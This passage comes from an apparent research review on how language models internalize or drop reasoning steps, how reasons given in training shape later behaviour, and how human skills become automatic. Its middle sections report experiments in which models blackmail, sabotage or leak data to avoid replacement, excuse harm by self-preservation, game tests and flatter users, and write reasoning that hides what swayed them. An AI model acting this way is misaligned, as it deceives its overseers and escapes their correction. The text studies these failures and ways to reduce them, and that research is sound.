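They conjecture that counters with a more compact solution are easier to internalize. This doesn't explain the result for the 16-state counter. Because 16 is a power of one prime, its prime-power factors sum to 16, which is more than the 13 for a 13-state counter. If the conjecture is right for the other counters, the network has replaced the written states with remainders that never appeared in the text.

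### An exact solution that drops the steps

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that internalization can succeed on every input. In their parity task, the input is a string of *d* bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at *k* hidden positions are 1. The written steps give the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, and so on. If the hidden bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the steps are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

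The theorem covers a simplified one-layer transformer. With high probability, it first learns to write the steps and then, as the trainer removes them from the left, learns to answer at once. The training time and the number of examples grow no faster than a fixed power of *d*, unlike in direct training. The finished network computes

answer = σ(−x₁ − x₂ − … − x_k)

where x₁ to x_k are the hidden bits and σ is a fixed function that gives 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones. For the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is −3, which is odd, so the answer is 1. The network never computes the earlier parities 1, 1 and 0. It satisfies the strict definition of internalization, yet only the last of its written steps remains.

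The network in the parity proof by Huang and colleagues does keep its intermediate steps, because each layer computes one level of them. Both networks give exactly correct answers, so checking those answers would not show which network had kept the steps.

The exact result is consistent with the counter networks' poor performance on shifted inputs. In the theorem, σ is part of the design and is correct for any total. The counter networks had to learn from examples how to take remainders, and few of those examples had unusual totals. Tsilivis and colleagues believe that this is the main reason for the difference, but they have not proved a version of the theorem in which the network also learns σ.

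### Inside a network that multiplies

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of a two-layer network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers while the trainer gradually deleted its written working. The network got all 1,000 test problems right. A network of the same design trained on answers alone got about 1% right, although 81% of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network trained that way did no better.

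To see what the successful network computes, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Each column of the answer has a total

ĉ_k = (sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of ĉ_k goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

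The network stores pairs of digits and looks them up later. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each factor and stores the pair at the position of an earlier token. When the network produces an answer digit, the second layer reads the pairs for that column from those positions. The hundreds digit depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The second layer reads the first pair from the position of b₀ and the other two from the position of b₂, along with the pairs that determine the carry. Each stored vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for the two digits. It identifies the pair, and a later part of the network must compute the product.

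Bai and colleagues also trained probes to predict the column total ĉ_k. The probes were much more accurate on the internalized network than on the one trained directly.

Intermediate results remain, but the network has reorganised them. It collects digit pairs column by column, whereas the written working goes row by row and never lists those pairs separately. The network might also hold the row totals, but Bai and colleagues did not look for them.

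Changing one digit of the problem changed the internalized network's output at the answer digits that depend on it. In the directly trained network, some of these dependencies were missing for the middle digits. The paper doesn't report erasing a stored pair to see whether the answer changed, so the evidence that the network uses its stored pairs is less direct than the evidence for look-ahead in Leela's network.

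Another experiment supports their account. They trained a network on answers alone but added a loss for predicting ĉ_k at each answer digit:

L = L_answer + λ × (average squared error in ĉ_k)

This network reached 99% without being trained on written steps, so a target for the column totals was enough to replace them. The network formed similar lookups, but it also had a head that attended to all the digits relevant to a column at once, so its procedure was slightly different.

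Bai and colleagues conclude that direct training fails because each middle digit depends on many distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out on a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The two papers disagree about why multiplication is hard to learn, but their disagreement does not affect the finding about stored digit pairs.

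### Step by step, or chaining the numbers

A network can also develop intermediate steps that nobody ever showed it. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer network from scratch to answer problems such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

with all results taken as remainders after division by 23. The network saw only problems and answers.

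When every line used the result of the line before it, the network trained on problems of up to five steps and solved all the test problems of those lengths, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Direct training had failed on the counter, where all the sequences were long. Here the problems started at one step, and the short ones may have helped the network learn, as shorter problems seem to have helped GPT-2 Small with multiplication.

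Lin and colleagues used activation patching to find out what the network passes from one step to the next. They altered the early numbers in a problem, sometimes keeping the second step's result, d, the same and sometimes changing it. For example, a = 4 + 6 followed by d = a + 5 makes d equal to 15, and so does a = 4 + 1 followed by d = a + 10. When d stayed the same, activations copied from the altered problem had much less effect beyond the second step. The network was therefore passing on the result of the step, as a step-by-step procedure would.

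They then trained the network on the same problems with the lines shuffled. It did much worse, especially when a line subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a. The table gives its accuracy on test problems with their lines in the usual order.

| Lines that subtract a variable | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 12% | 5% |
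| 4 | – | – | 3% |

A random guess among 23 answers would be right about 4% of the time, so the network was guessing on five-step problems with two or more such lines.

Lin and colleagues think this network chains the numbers together. In the first example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 is correct. If the second line becomes b = 3 − a, the chain still gives 9, but the right answer is 22. Chaining doesn't depend on the order of the lines, and their order in the test made little difference to this network. Subtracted variables hardly affected the network that had learned from ordered lines.

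The shortcut did not fit even the training data well. A quarter of the lines after the first subtract a variable, so only about a third of the five-step problems contain no such line. Training therefore penalised the shortcut often, but the network still learned nothing better. The counter networks, by contrast, learned something that worked on their training distribution but failed when the inputs shifted.

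### What decides which steps survive

A regular layout helps networks keep intermediate steps. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the network worked step by step when each line used the previous result, so it never had to identify which earlier line defined a variable. Similarly, the counter networks could internalize their states when the long calculation stayed at one position. A network that succeeds because of the layout may keep the arithmetic of a procedure but lack the ability to track variables, which it would need if the same problem were written in another order.

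Supervision also affects which steps remain. The column totals gave the multiplying network a target for an intermediate value, which it learned to compute. When a trainer deletes the written steps and compares only the remaining text, the network can use any calculation that produces this text and that its architecture allows. The parity network, for example, has only one layer, so it cannot carry out a sequence of hidden steps.

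The range of training data affects how far the result can be trusted. A network that replaces many small operations with one large one must learn that operation for all the values it may be given. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) describes earlier experiments with made-up symbols in which networks needed data with many combinations of facts, and generalised only long after they had fitted the training examples.

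These studies used different tasks and networks, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. Tsilivis and colleagues shifted the inputs but did not trace the internal computation. Bai and colleagues found stored digit pairs but tested only ordinary held-out problems, so the multiplying network might also fail on an unusual mix of digits.

A trainer can avoid some of the loss by keeping the model able to write out its steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a counter network on a mixture of examples with long, short and missing chains, each with a token that gave the length of the answer. Depending on that token, the model could answer at once or write every state. Writing every state could improve its results on shifted inputs, but the network trained by gradual removal could not recover this way.

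### Large models that answer without writing

A large language model that immediately answers a question requiring several steps may have worked out the steps, or it may have learned a direct association, such as the one between the Louvre and Europe. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without finding the year, because her name often appears near "United States" or because that is a common answer. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

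*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked them to combine two facts without writing out their reasoning. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. These successes are good evidence of unwritten reasoning, since the models could not have memorized the combination. They are not evidence that the models internalized a written chain, because the experiments did not first teach the models to write that chain and then remove it.

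Lin and colleagues gave three-step arithmetic problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and asked for only the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on problems with no subtracted variables to about 30% on problems with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, which suggests that it was chaining numbers too.

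All four models date from 2024, so these results don't show how much a current model can work out without written reasoning. Showing internalization would take more than a better score. Researchers would need to know which steps the model previously wrote out, and then find it still performing those steps in its activations after it stopped writing them.

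## Do the reasons given in training shape behaviour after they are removed?

Reasons given in training can change what a model does in situations its training examples didn't cover, even if nobody repeats those reasons when it acts. But the effect is often fragile, and a model can keep endorsing a reason it no longer acts on.

After the reason for an action is removed, a model might still act the same way but no longer do so to achieve the goal. Experiments on this question differ in where the reasons appear.

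- *In training only*: documents or example answers explain the behaviour, and the model acts later without them.
- *In a dropped prompt*: the model reads the reasons in a prompt while it writes its own training examples, and the trainer deletes the prompt before training on them.
- *At run time*: the model writes out reasons before it acts.

When a model writes reasons at run time, its action may depend on the text it has just produced, so good behaviour doesn't show that the reasons would have any effect without that text. To test whether their effect persists in the weights, the trainer has to remove all the written reasons. Many experiments do this only partly, because they remove the trainer's explanation but let the model write its own.

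### Training a prompt into the weights

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without a prompt as it used to behave with one. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at Anthropic applied it to a prompt that made a language model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt took up space in the model's input and cost computation every time, so they trained the model to reduce

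KL(p₀(X | C), p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is a text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. The loss is zero when p_θ predicts text without the prompt exactly as p₀ does with it. This differs from training the model to reproduce the prompt. For example, if the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the original model predicts 64 next, and context distillation would train the model to predict 64 without the list.

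In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) train a model to do without both its instructions and its written reasoning. The model first reads the instructions and a task, reasons in a scratchpad and gives an answer. They then train it to give the same answer from the task alone. The instructions can include explanations, and distilling new instructions later can overwrite the old ones.

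In both methods, the student trains on text that someone else chose or that the model wrote with the prompt in its context. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student instead writes its own responses without the prompt, and a teacher that has the prompt supplies the target probabilities. Training therefore corrects the responses the student tends to produce, much as expert iteration labels positions from the apprentice's own games.

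Suppose a prompt tells a travel assistant to recommend the train because the airport is closed. A student trained only on ordinary travel questions can learn to recommend the train without learning why. If a user mentions that the airport has reopened, the prompted teacher has a reason to change its advice, but the student may keep recommending the train. As with a planner's objective, the training data have to include cases where the reason changes the answer.

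A trainer can also teach the student to state the reason. *Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024) trains the student to imitate the teacher's responses and to generate the missing prompt, with an explanation of why its output should change. Each task has its own part of the loss, and neither part requires the student's behaviour to depend on the reason it states.

Another test is to put the prompt back. A student that has fully absorbed the prompt's information should do equally well with or without the prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports a gap in performance between the two conditions late in training. The paper proposes training the model's output with the prompt to match its output without it, which narrowed the gap substantially.

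### Two reasons for the same taste in cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether different reasons can make identical examples teach different values. They gave the reasons in documents that a model read before it saw any examples of the desired behaviour. A *Model Spec* is a developer's description of how a model should behave, and *midtraining* is a training stage between general pretraining and the later fine-tuning on examples.

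*Model Spec Midtraining* started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B and a set of conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone could prefer cream cheese because it is affordable or because it is American. One copy read synthetic documents that explained the assistant's tastes by affordability, and the other read documents that explained them by pro-American values. The paper's published dataset includes a mock survey of the assistant's favourite cheeses and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack written in the assistant's name.

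Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations. The affordability model went on to prefer cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each result is an average over four training runs.

To test whether the documents alone could have taught the values, Li and colleagues trained control models on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly than models also trained on those conversations. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, another control showed that the documents have to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention both.

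Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and used a stricter measure. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, they calculated

T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose the score is 40 with neither kind of training, 42 with the cheese conversations, 50 with the documents and 60 with both. The result is 60 − 42 − 50 + 40 = 8. The documents added 10 points without the conversations and 18 with them, so the combination accounts for the other 8. If the result is zero, the documents shifted the model's opinions but did not change what it learned from the conversations.

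Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for American values but not for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. The results suggest that the effect is small and varies from model to model, but they don't refute the original finding, because Baines and colleagues ran each condition only once and had to reconstruct some of the materials.

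A preference for cheap clothes also does not show that the model chooses cream cheese because it is affordable. The model could have learned its cheese preferences as fixed tastes and, separately, a general liking for affordable things. If affordability is the reason for its choice, it should switch to Brie when Brie becomes cheaper than cream cheese.

### An agent that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious choice. A model in charge of a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The documents explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The later fine-tuning used only simple conversations.

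| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful choices | Qwen3-32B, harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also did better than training only on conversations with written reasoning. This advantage can disappear with enough fine-tuning. On Qwen3, fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning eventually brought harmful choices close to zero without any documents.

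This result has held up better than the cheese result. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they found harmful choices in 3% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3. They then trained their own Qwen2.5 models with 2% of the example answers reversed to contradict the spec. The rate of harmful choices rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. The documents reduced the effect of the bad examples but did not eliminate it.

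Li and colleagues tested whether explanations have benefits that more detailed rules don't. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one also included explanations of the values behind them, and one included enough subrules to match the explanations in length. Both longer versions reduced harmful choices, but explanations were better than subrules at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

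The models could still reason in writing during these tests. The Decoder reports that models without the documents often excused harmful actions by appealing to urgency or self-preservation, while models trained on them wrote about accepting their own impermanence. The documents may have worked by changing what the model writes before it acts. Training on them changed the weights, but the experiment doesn't show that this would affect the model's actions if it couldn't reason in writing first.

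### Teaching Claude why

A few days later, Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a similar investigation of its own models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 on *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant did not take the harmful option, which lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then had the model write its training responses with an added instruction in the prompt. The best version told it to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. These responses discussed ethics more, and the researchers deleted the instruction before training the model on them.

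| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, harmful option refused | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses written with the extra instruction | 29M | 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85M | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3M | 1% |

The advice dataset is the most interesting because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only explains how to handle it. Training on it still improved the model's behaviour when the model faced dilemmas of its own. Kutasov and colleagues report that this dataset produced the same improvement as the 85-million-token one with 28 times fewer tokens.

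They conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their comparisons fit this conclusion but change more than the reasons. In the advice dataset, the model finished by rewriting each response to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude more closely. Leaving out that step raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. A rewrite can improve the advice as well as the reasons for it, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the reasons.

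The model in these tests could also reason in writing. Kutasov and colleagues made the training data with extended thinking (separate reasoning written before the answer) turned off, so the reasons in the data are explanations within the answers. But their examples from the honeypot tests include long passages of reasoning. In one, a model trained on the advice dataset considers five options, including blackmail, before it decides to comply with its own decommissioning. The training made such reasoning more likely but did not remove the need for it.

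### Right answers with the wrong purpose

If good reasons in a deleted prompt can improve behaviour, bad reasons might make it worse even when every training answer is correct. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested this in 2025. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of several test cases had the wrong expected output. A program could pass that test only by gaming it, treating its input as a special case.

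1. A prompt encouraged the model to pass every test, even if it had to write special cases. It gamed the tests 28% of the time.
2. The researchers generated ten responses to each problem and kept only honest solutions. They used another model to detect gaming and checked the final set by hand.
3. They deleted the encouragement from the prompt and trained the model on the honest solutions, including the reasoning written before them.
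4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The model gamed the tests more often than before training. When the researchers kept the encouragement in the prompt, training on the same honest solutions reduced gaming.

The reasoning in the training data suggests why. Half of the responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was incorrect. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect test but decided to implement the correct logic first. However, when Azarbal sampled ten responses at random, she judged seven harmless, one borderline and two suspicious.

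One explanation is that the model learned to think about passing the tests, which then led it to game them. Another is *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. This tends to work only when teacher and student start from the same base model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Gaming increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already gamed the tests often. In every model, though, deleting the encouragement led to more gaming than keeping it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. It may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

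The filtering may also have contributed. When a problem is hard to game, a model may think about gaming it and then solve it honestly, and the filter keeps the response. The training set could then contain a lot of reasoning about gaming, even though the solutions are honest. In this explanation too, the reasoning text causes the increase in gaming. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test this directly. If gaming no longer increased, the effect must have depended on the text.

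In this experiment, the training data showed the right action alongside traces of the wrong purpose. The model learned something about that purpose, even though the data never showed it leading to the wrong action.

### Reversing the change of prompt

The group then turned the effect to a useful purpose. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that generates responses under a prompt discouraging misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had permitted it. Training lowers

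−log P(response | training prompt)

for a response that the model wrote under a different prompt. If the response is better behaved than the training prompt calls for, the update teaches the model to behave well despite the prompt.

| Experiment | Prompt while writing | Prompt while training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, honeypots | Encourages ethical reflection | No such encouragement | Less misbehaviour |
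| Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner | Encourages passing the tests | No such encouragement | More gaming |
| Recontextualization | Discourages gaming | Permits or requests gaming | Less gaming |

Recontextualization reduced gaming even when the scoring system rewarded it. The gaming included special-casing code, overwriting evaluation functions, flattering users and satisfying a scoring rule at the expense of a good answer. In an early version of the scoring-rule experiment, using the same prompt to write responses and to train on them increased gaming, whether the prompt encouraged gaming, discouraged it or was neutral. Gaming fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the writing prompt. Training prompts that discouraged gaming or were irrelevant to it didn't help.

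Recontextualization made some models slightly worse at following instructions, as one might expect after training on responses that disregard the prompt. In one deception experiment with an accurate lie detector, it reduced the deception rate from 11.2% to 6.0%, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.4%. Recontextualization had seemed much better with a weaker detector, but the group later found that random replacement prompts worked about as well because of a side effect of the training algorithm.

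Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect. Adding an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved training responses reduced misbehaviour further, although the same instruction increases misbehaviour when the model follows it.

### Did the written reason cause the action?

All these methods use text that gives reasons, but the reasons a model writes may not have produced its action. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often use a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. If written reasons are sometimes made up afterwards, training on them might teach a model to give better explanations without changing how it chooses actions.

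Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the professor, its reasoning has left out something that affected its choice.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes such tests on models from many developers and compares their reasoning with their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged it in 97.8% of its reasoning texts and 5.3% of its answers. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches. Even the study's main measures disagreed, as one classifier rated 69.7% of cases faithful and another rated 82.6%.

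*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues in reply that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to notice a good argument for option B and choose B because of that argument. Written reasoning that gave only the argument would be incomplete but not false. Keyword searches can also err in the other direction, since a model can mention a hint that did not influence it.

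The objection is also weaker against experiments that change the reasons in the training data and measure what the model does. Li and colleagues trained models on different documents, then gave them identical examples. The models made different choices, so the documents had an effect whether or not the models' explanations were accurate. In the experiment with honest programs, the reasoning about tests did not lead to gaming in any training response, but training on it still seems to have affected later behaviour. A reason can therefore affect the student's behaviour even if it did not influence the teacher's action.

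The objection remains strong against inferring a trained model's motive from its explanations. A model that writes thoughtfully about ethics before refusing to blackmail someone may refuse because of that reasoning, or it may have learned the reasoning and the refusal separately.

### A disposition, a belief or a dependence on the end

Training on reasons can leave a model with a *disposition* to act in a certain way, a *stated belief* that it expresses when asked, or a *working dependence* on the action's goal, so that the model acts differently when the action no longer serves that goal. There is good evidence for dispositions and stated beliefs, but much less for a working dependence.

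Dispositions vary in how long they last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs choosing good or bad actions and their reasons for doing so. The effects mostly faded after training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On tests of agents, the version trained on documents about good AIs did no better on average than the version trained on documents about bad ones.

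Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. Their later training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. This may explain the difference, although the documents and models differed too. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which applied the approach to Gemini 3 Flash, credits the later example conversations with making the traits robust in unfamiliar situations.

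Baines and colleagues separated stated beliefs from behaviour in an invented world where an AI assigns trading runs to crews. One group of models trained on documents describing dispatchers that follow a charter, whose rules favour crews with less recent work. Another group trained on documents describing dispatchers that maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Both groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In later tests where they favoured different crews, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

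Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

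Varying prices partly tests what the choice depends on. After training on the ambiguous examples, the charter model kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. After the 164 conflicting examples, it chose that crew much less often when the extra cost was high, although it still endorsed rules that never mention cost.

The profit model also has to use the prices, because the cheapest crew changes from run to run. This shows that it depends on cost, which is a means to profit. In these runs the payment is the same whichever crew sails, so the cheapest crew always brings the most profit. Suppose one crew charges 100, another charges 120, and the payment is 200. Their profits are then 100 and 80. If the payment rises to 240 for the more expensive crew alone, that crew brings a profit of 120. A model that depends on profit as an end would now pick the more expensive crew,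 while one that has only learned to save money would still pick the cheaper one.

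## What happens to reasons when people practise a skill until it is automatic?

People who practise a skill until it is automatic stop working through the reasons for each step, but they usually still can. Psychologists studied this change long before anyone trained a network to copy a tree search. One influential account, *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982), also compares it to compiling a program and calls it *knowledge compilation*.

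### How the steps disappear

In Anderson's account, a learner begins with facts, such as a theorem in a textbook or a friend's phone number, and some general rules for using them. The learner has to recall each fact and hold it in mind, which is slow and leads to mistakes. With practice, the facts turn into rules of the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN do this", which the learner can apply without recalling the facts.

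Part of this process is *composition*, which merges rules that follow one another. Suppose a child is adding up a column of digits, has a running total of 4, and comes to an 8. Two rules apply in turn:

1. IF the goal is to add in a digit, THEN set a new goal of adding that digit to the running total.
2. IF the goal is to add two digits and you know their sum, THEN give the sum as the result.

After enough practice, the two rules merge into one: IF the goal is to add in a digit and you know the sum of that digit and the running total, THEN give the sum as the result. The child still gets 12, but no longer sets the intermediate goal of adding 8 to 4, which was the reason for recalling that 8 + 4 = 12.

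The other part is *proceduralization*, which builds facts into the rules. At first, someone who wants to dial Mary's number recalls 432-2815 and dials it digit by digit, using rules that would work for any number. Eventually a single rule is enough: IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815.

This rule still depends on a goal, so someone who doesn't want to call Mary won't dial. But it doesn't check whether the number is still hers, so if Mary changes her number, the rule produces the old one until the caller notices.

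Missing checks can also be dangerous. Anderson imagines a procedure that includes pulling a lever. A beginner can stop before that step and consider whether it would do any harm in the current situation. Once the step is part of a compiled sequence, many of these checks are gone. Some AI systems avoid this by storing a plan's conditions along with it. Anderson thinks people have some protection because they compile skills gradually and are still partly monitoring their actions when a missing check first causes trouble.

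Some of his evidence comes from a student learning geometry. The first time the student needed a theorem about congruent triangles, he kept rereading it and matched it to the diagram one part at a time, with long pauses. A few problems later, he named the theorem "right off the top of my head" and no longer recited it. This fits the theory, but the student might instead have been running through the same steps silently and faster.

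### Remembering the answer instead

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, offers a different explanation. According to his *instance theory*, people store every encounter with a problem as a separate memory. Practice adds to these memories without changing the calculation, and after enough encounters people recall the answer instead of working it out. For example, children first add 3 and 4 by counting and later just remember 7.

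Logan describes this as a race. When a familiar problem comes up, the person starts to calculate while memories of earlier encounters also compete to supply the answer, and the fastest one wins. The time each memory takes varies at random, so the more memories there are, the sooner the first one is likely to arrive. The gains shrink because a fast time is hard to beat. Logan shows that the average time to retrieve an answer approximately follows

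T = a + b × N^(−c)

where N is the number of encounters, a is the fastest time that practice can achieve, b is the time that practice can save, and c is the rate of learning.

He tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people check statements such as A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the alphabet, and each extra letter adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. Each person practised 80 problems 72 times each over 12 sessions. By the end, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, so they were no longer counting. In the next session they had to use the other half of the alphabet, and the extra time per letter rose again to about 400 milliseconds. Practice had barely improved their counting, but they could still count when they had no answer to remember.

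Unlike the scores that Samuel's checkers program stored from earlier work, each memory in Logan's theory includes the goal the person had at the time, so an answer that served one goal need not come up when the person has another. In one experiment, some people always decided whether a string of letters was a word, while others alternated between that question and whether they could pronounce it. The first group gained more from seeing the same strings again, yet both groups were about equally good at estimating how often they had seen each string. The second group had the memories, but an answer to one question was less useful for the other. The difference in gains was much less clear when Logan compared the alternating task with always judging pronunciation.

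Later experiments support parts of both theories. Rickard found that people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th time they saw a problem. But their times followed the kind of curve Logan described only within each strategy, not across the switch, which Rickard takes as evidence against instance theory. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass found evidence for both rules and remembered examples in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill* (1997). They also describe an experiment by Kessler in which people practised either working out what a piece of code does or writing code to produce a given result. People became much better at the task they had practised than at the reverse. So someone can become quick at seeing what an action leads to without becoming equally quick at choosing an action to reach a given goal.

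### A formula that outlives its reason

In the best-known experiments on practised solutions, Abraham Luchins in 1942 asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one of his problems, in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice. If A, B and C are the sizes of the jugs in the order listed, the formula is B − A − 2C.

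Luchins gave people several problems that this formula solves, followed by others with a much shorter solution.

| Kind of problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | Shorter solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Both methods work | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| Only the shorter method works | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

In the second problem, filling the 23-unit jug and pouring off 3 units is enough, but most people who had practised the formula kept using it. In one group of college freshmen, the formula accounted for about 77% of the solutions to the first two problems of this kind. Psychologists call this persistence the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set.

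The people who kept using the formula resemble the policy that fetches the key even when the door is open. Their longer solution still worked, though, and using it was no great mistake, because a person who already knows a formula may save effort by not looking for another. Anderson sees the effect as a by-product of a useful habit, since a method that has just worked several times will probably work again.

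In the third problem, the formula gives 42 units instead of 25, and many people gave up and said the problem was impossible. They could tell that 42 was wrong, so they were still comparing the result with the target. But the habit had narrowed their search so much that they missed an easy subtraction.

Crooks and McNeil gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number increased. They tested this because Luchins had reported informally that the amount of practice made no difference.

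### Chess experts who miss a shorter win

Luchins's volunteers had practised for only a few minutes, and experts might be more flexible. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested this with chess positions that had both a familiar solution and a better one.

One position allowed a five-move *smothered mate*, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king boxed in by its own pieces. It also allowed a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Strong players asked for the quickest win found the smothered mate but missed the shorter one. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players found the three-move solution, according to Scientific American. They therefore had the skill to find it, but the familiar pattern had kept them from seeing it.

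Seeing a familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. A standard deviation in chess is conventionally 200 rating points, so the difference is about 600 points, which gives the weaker player an expected score of only 3% against the stronger one. But the effect was smaller in more expert players, which is the opposite of what we would expect if expertise simply made people rigid.

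The researchers also recorded players' eye movements (reviewed in Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*). After finding the familiar solution, players said, and sincerely believed, that they were looking for a better one. But their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had, so they were mostly looking at information that supported their first idea.

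This resembles a tree search guided by a strong prior. However, the players seem never to have found the better move, whereas Leela did at some stage in its forgotten puzzles.

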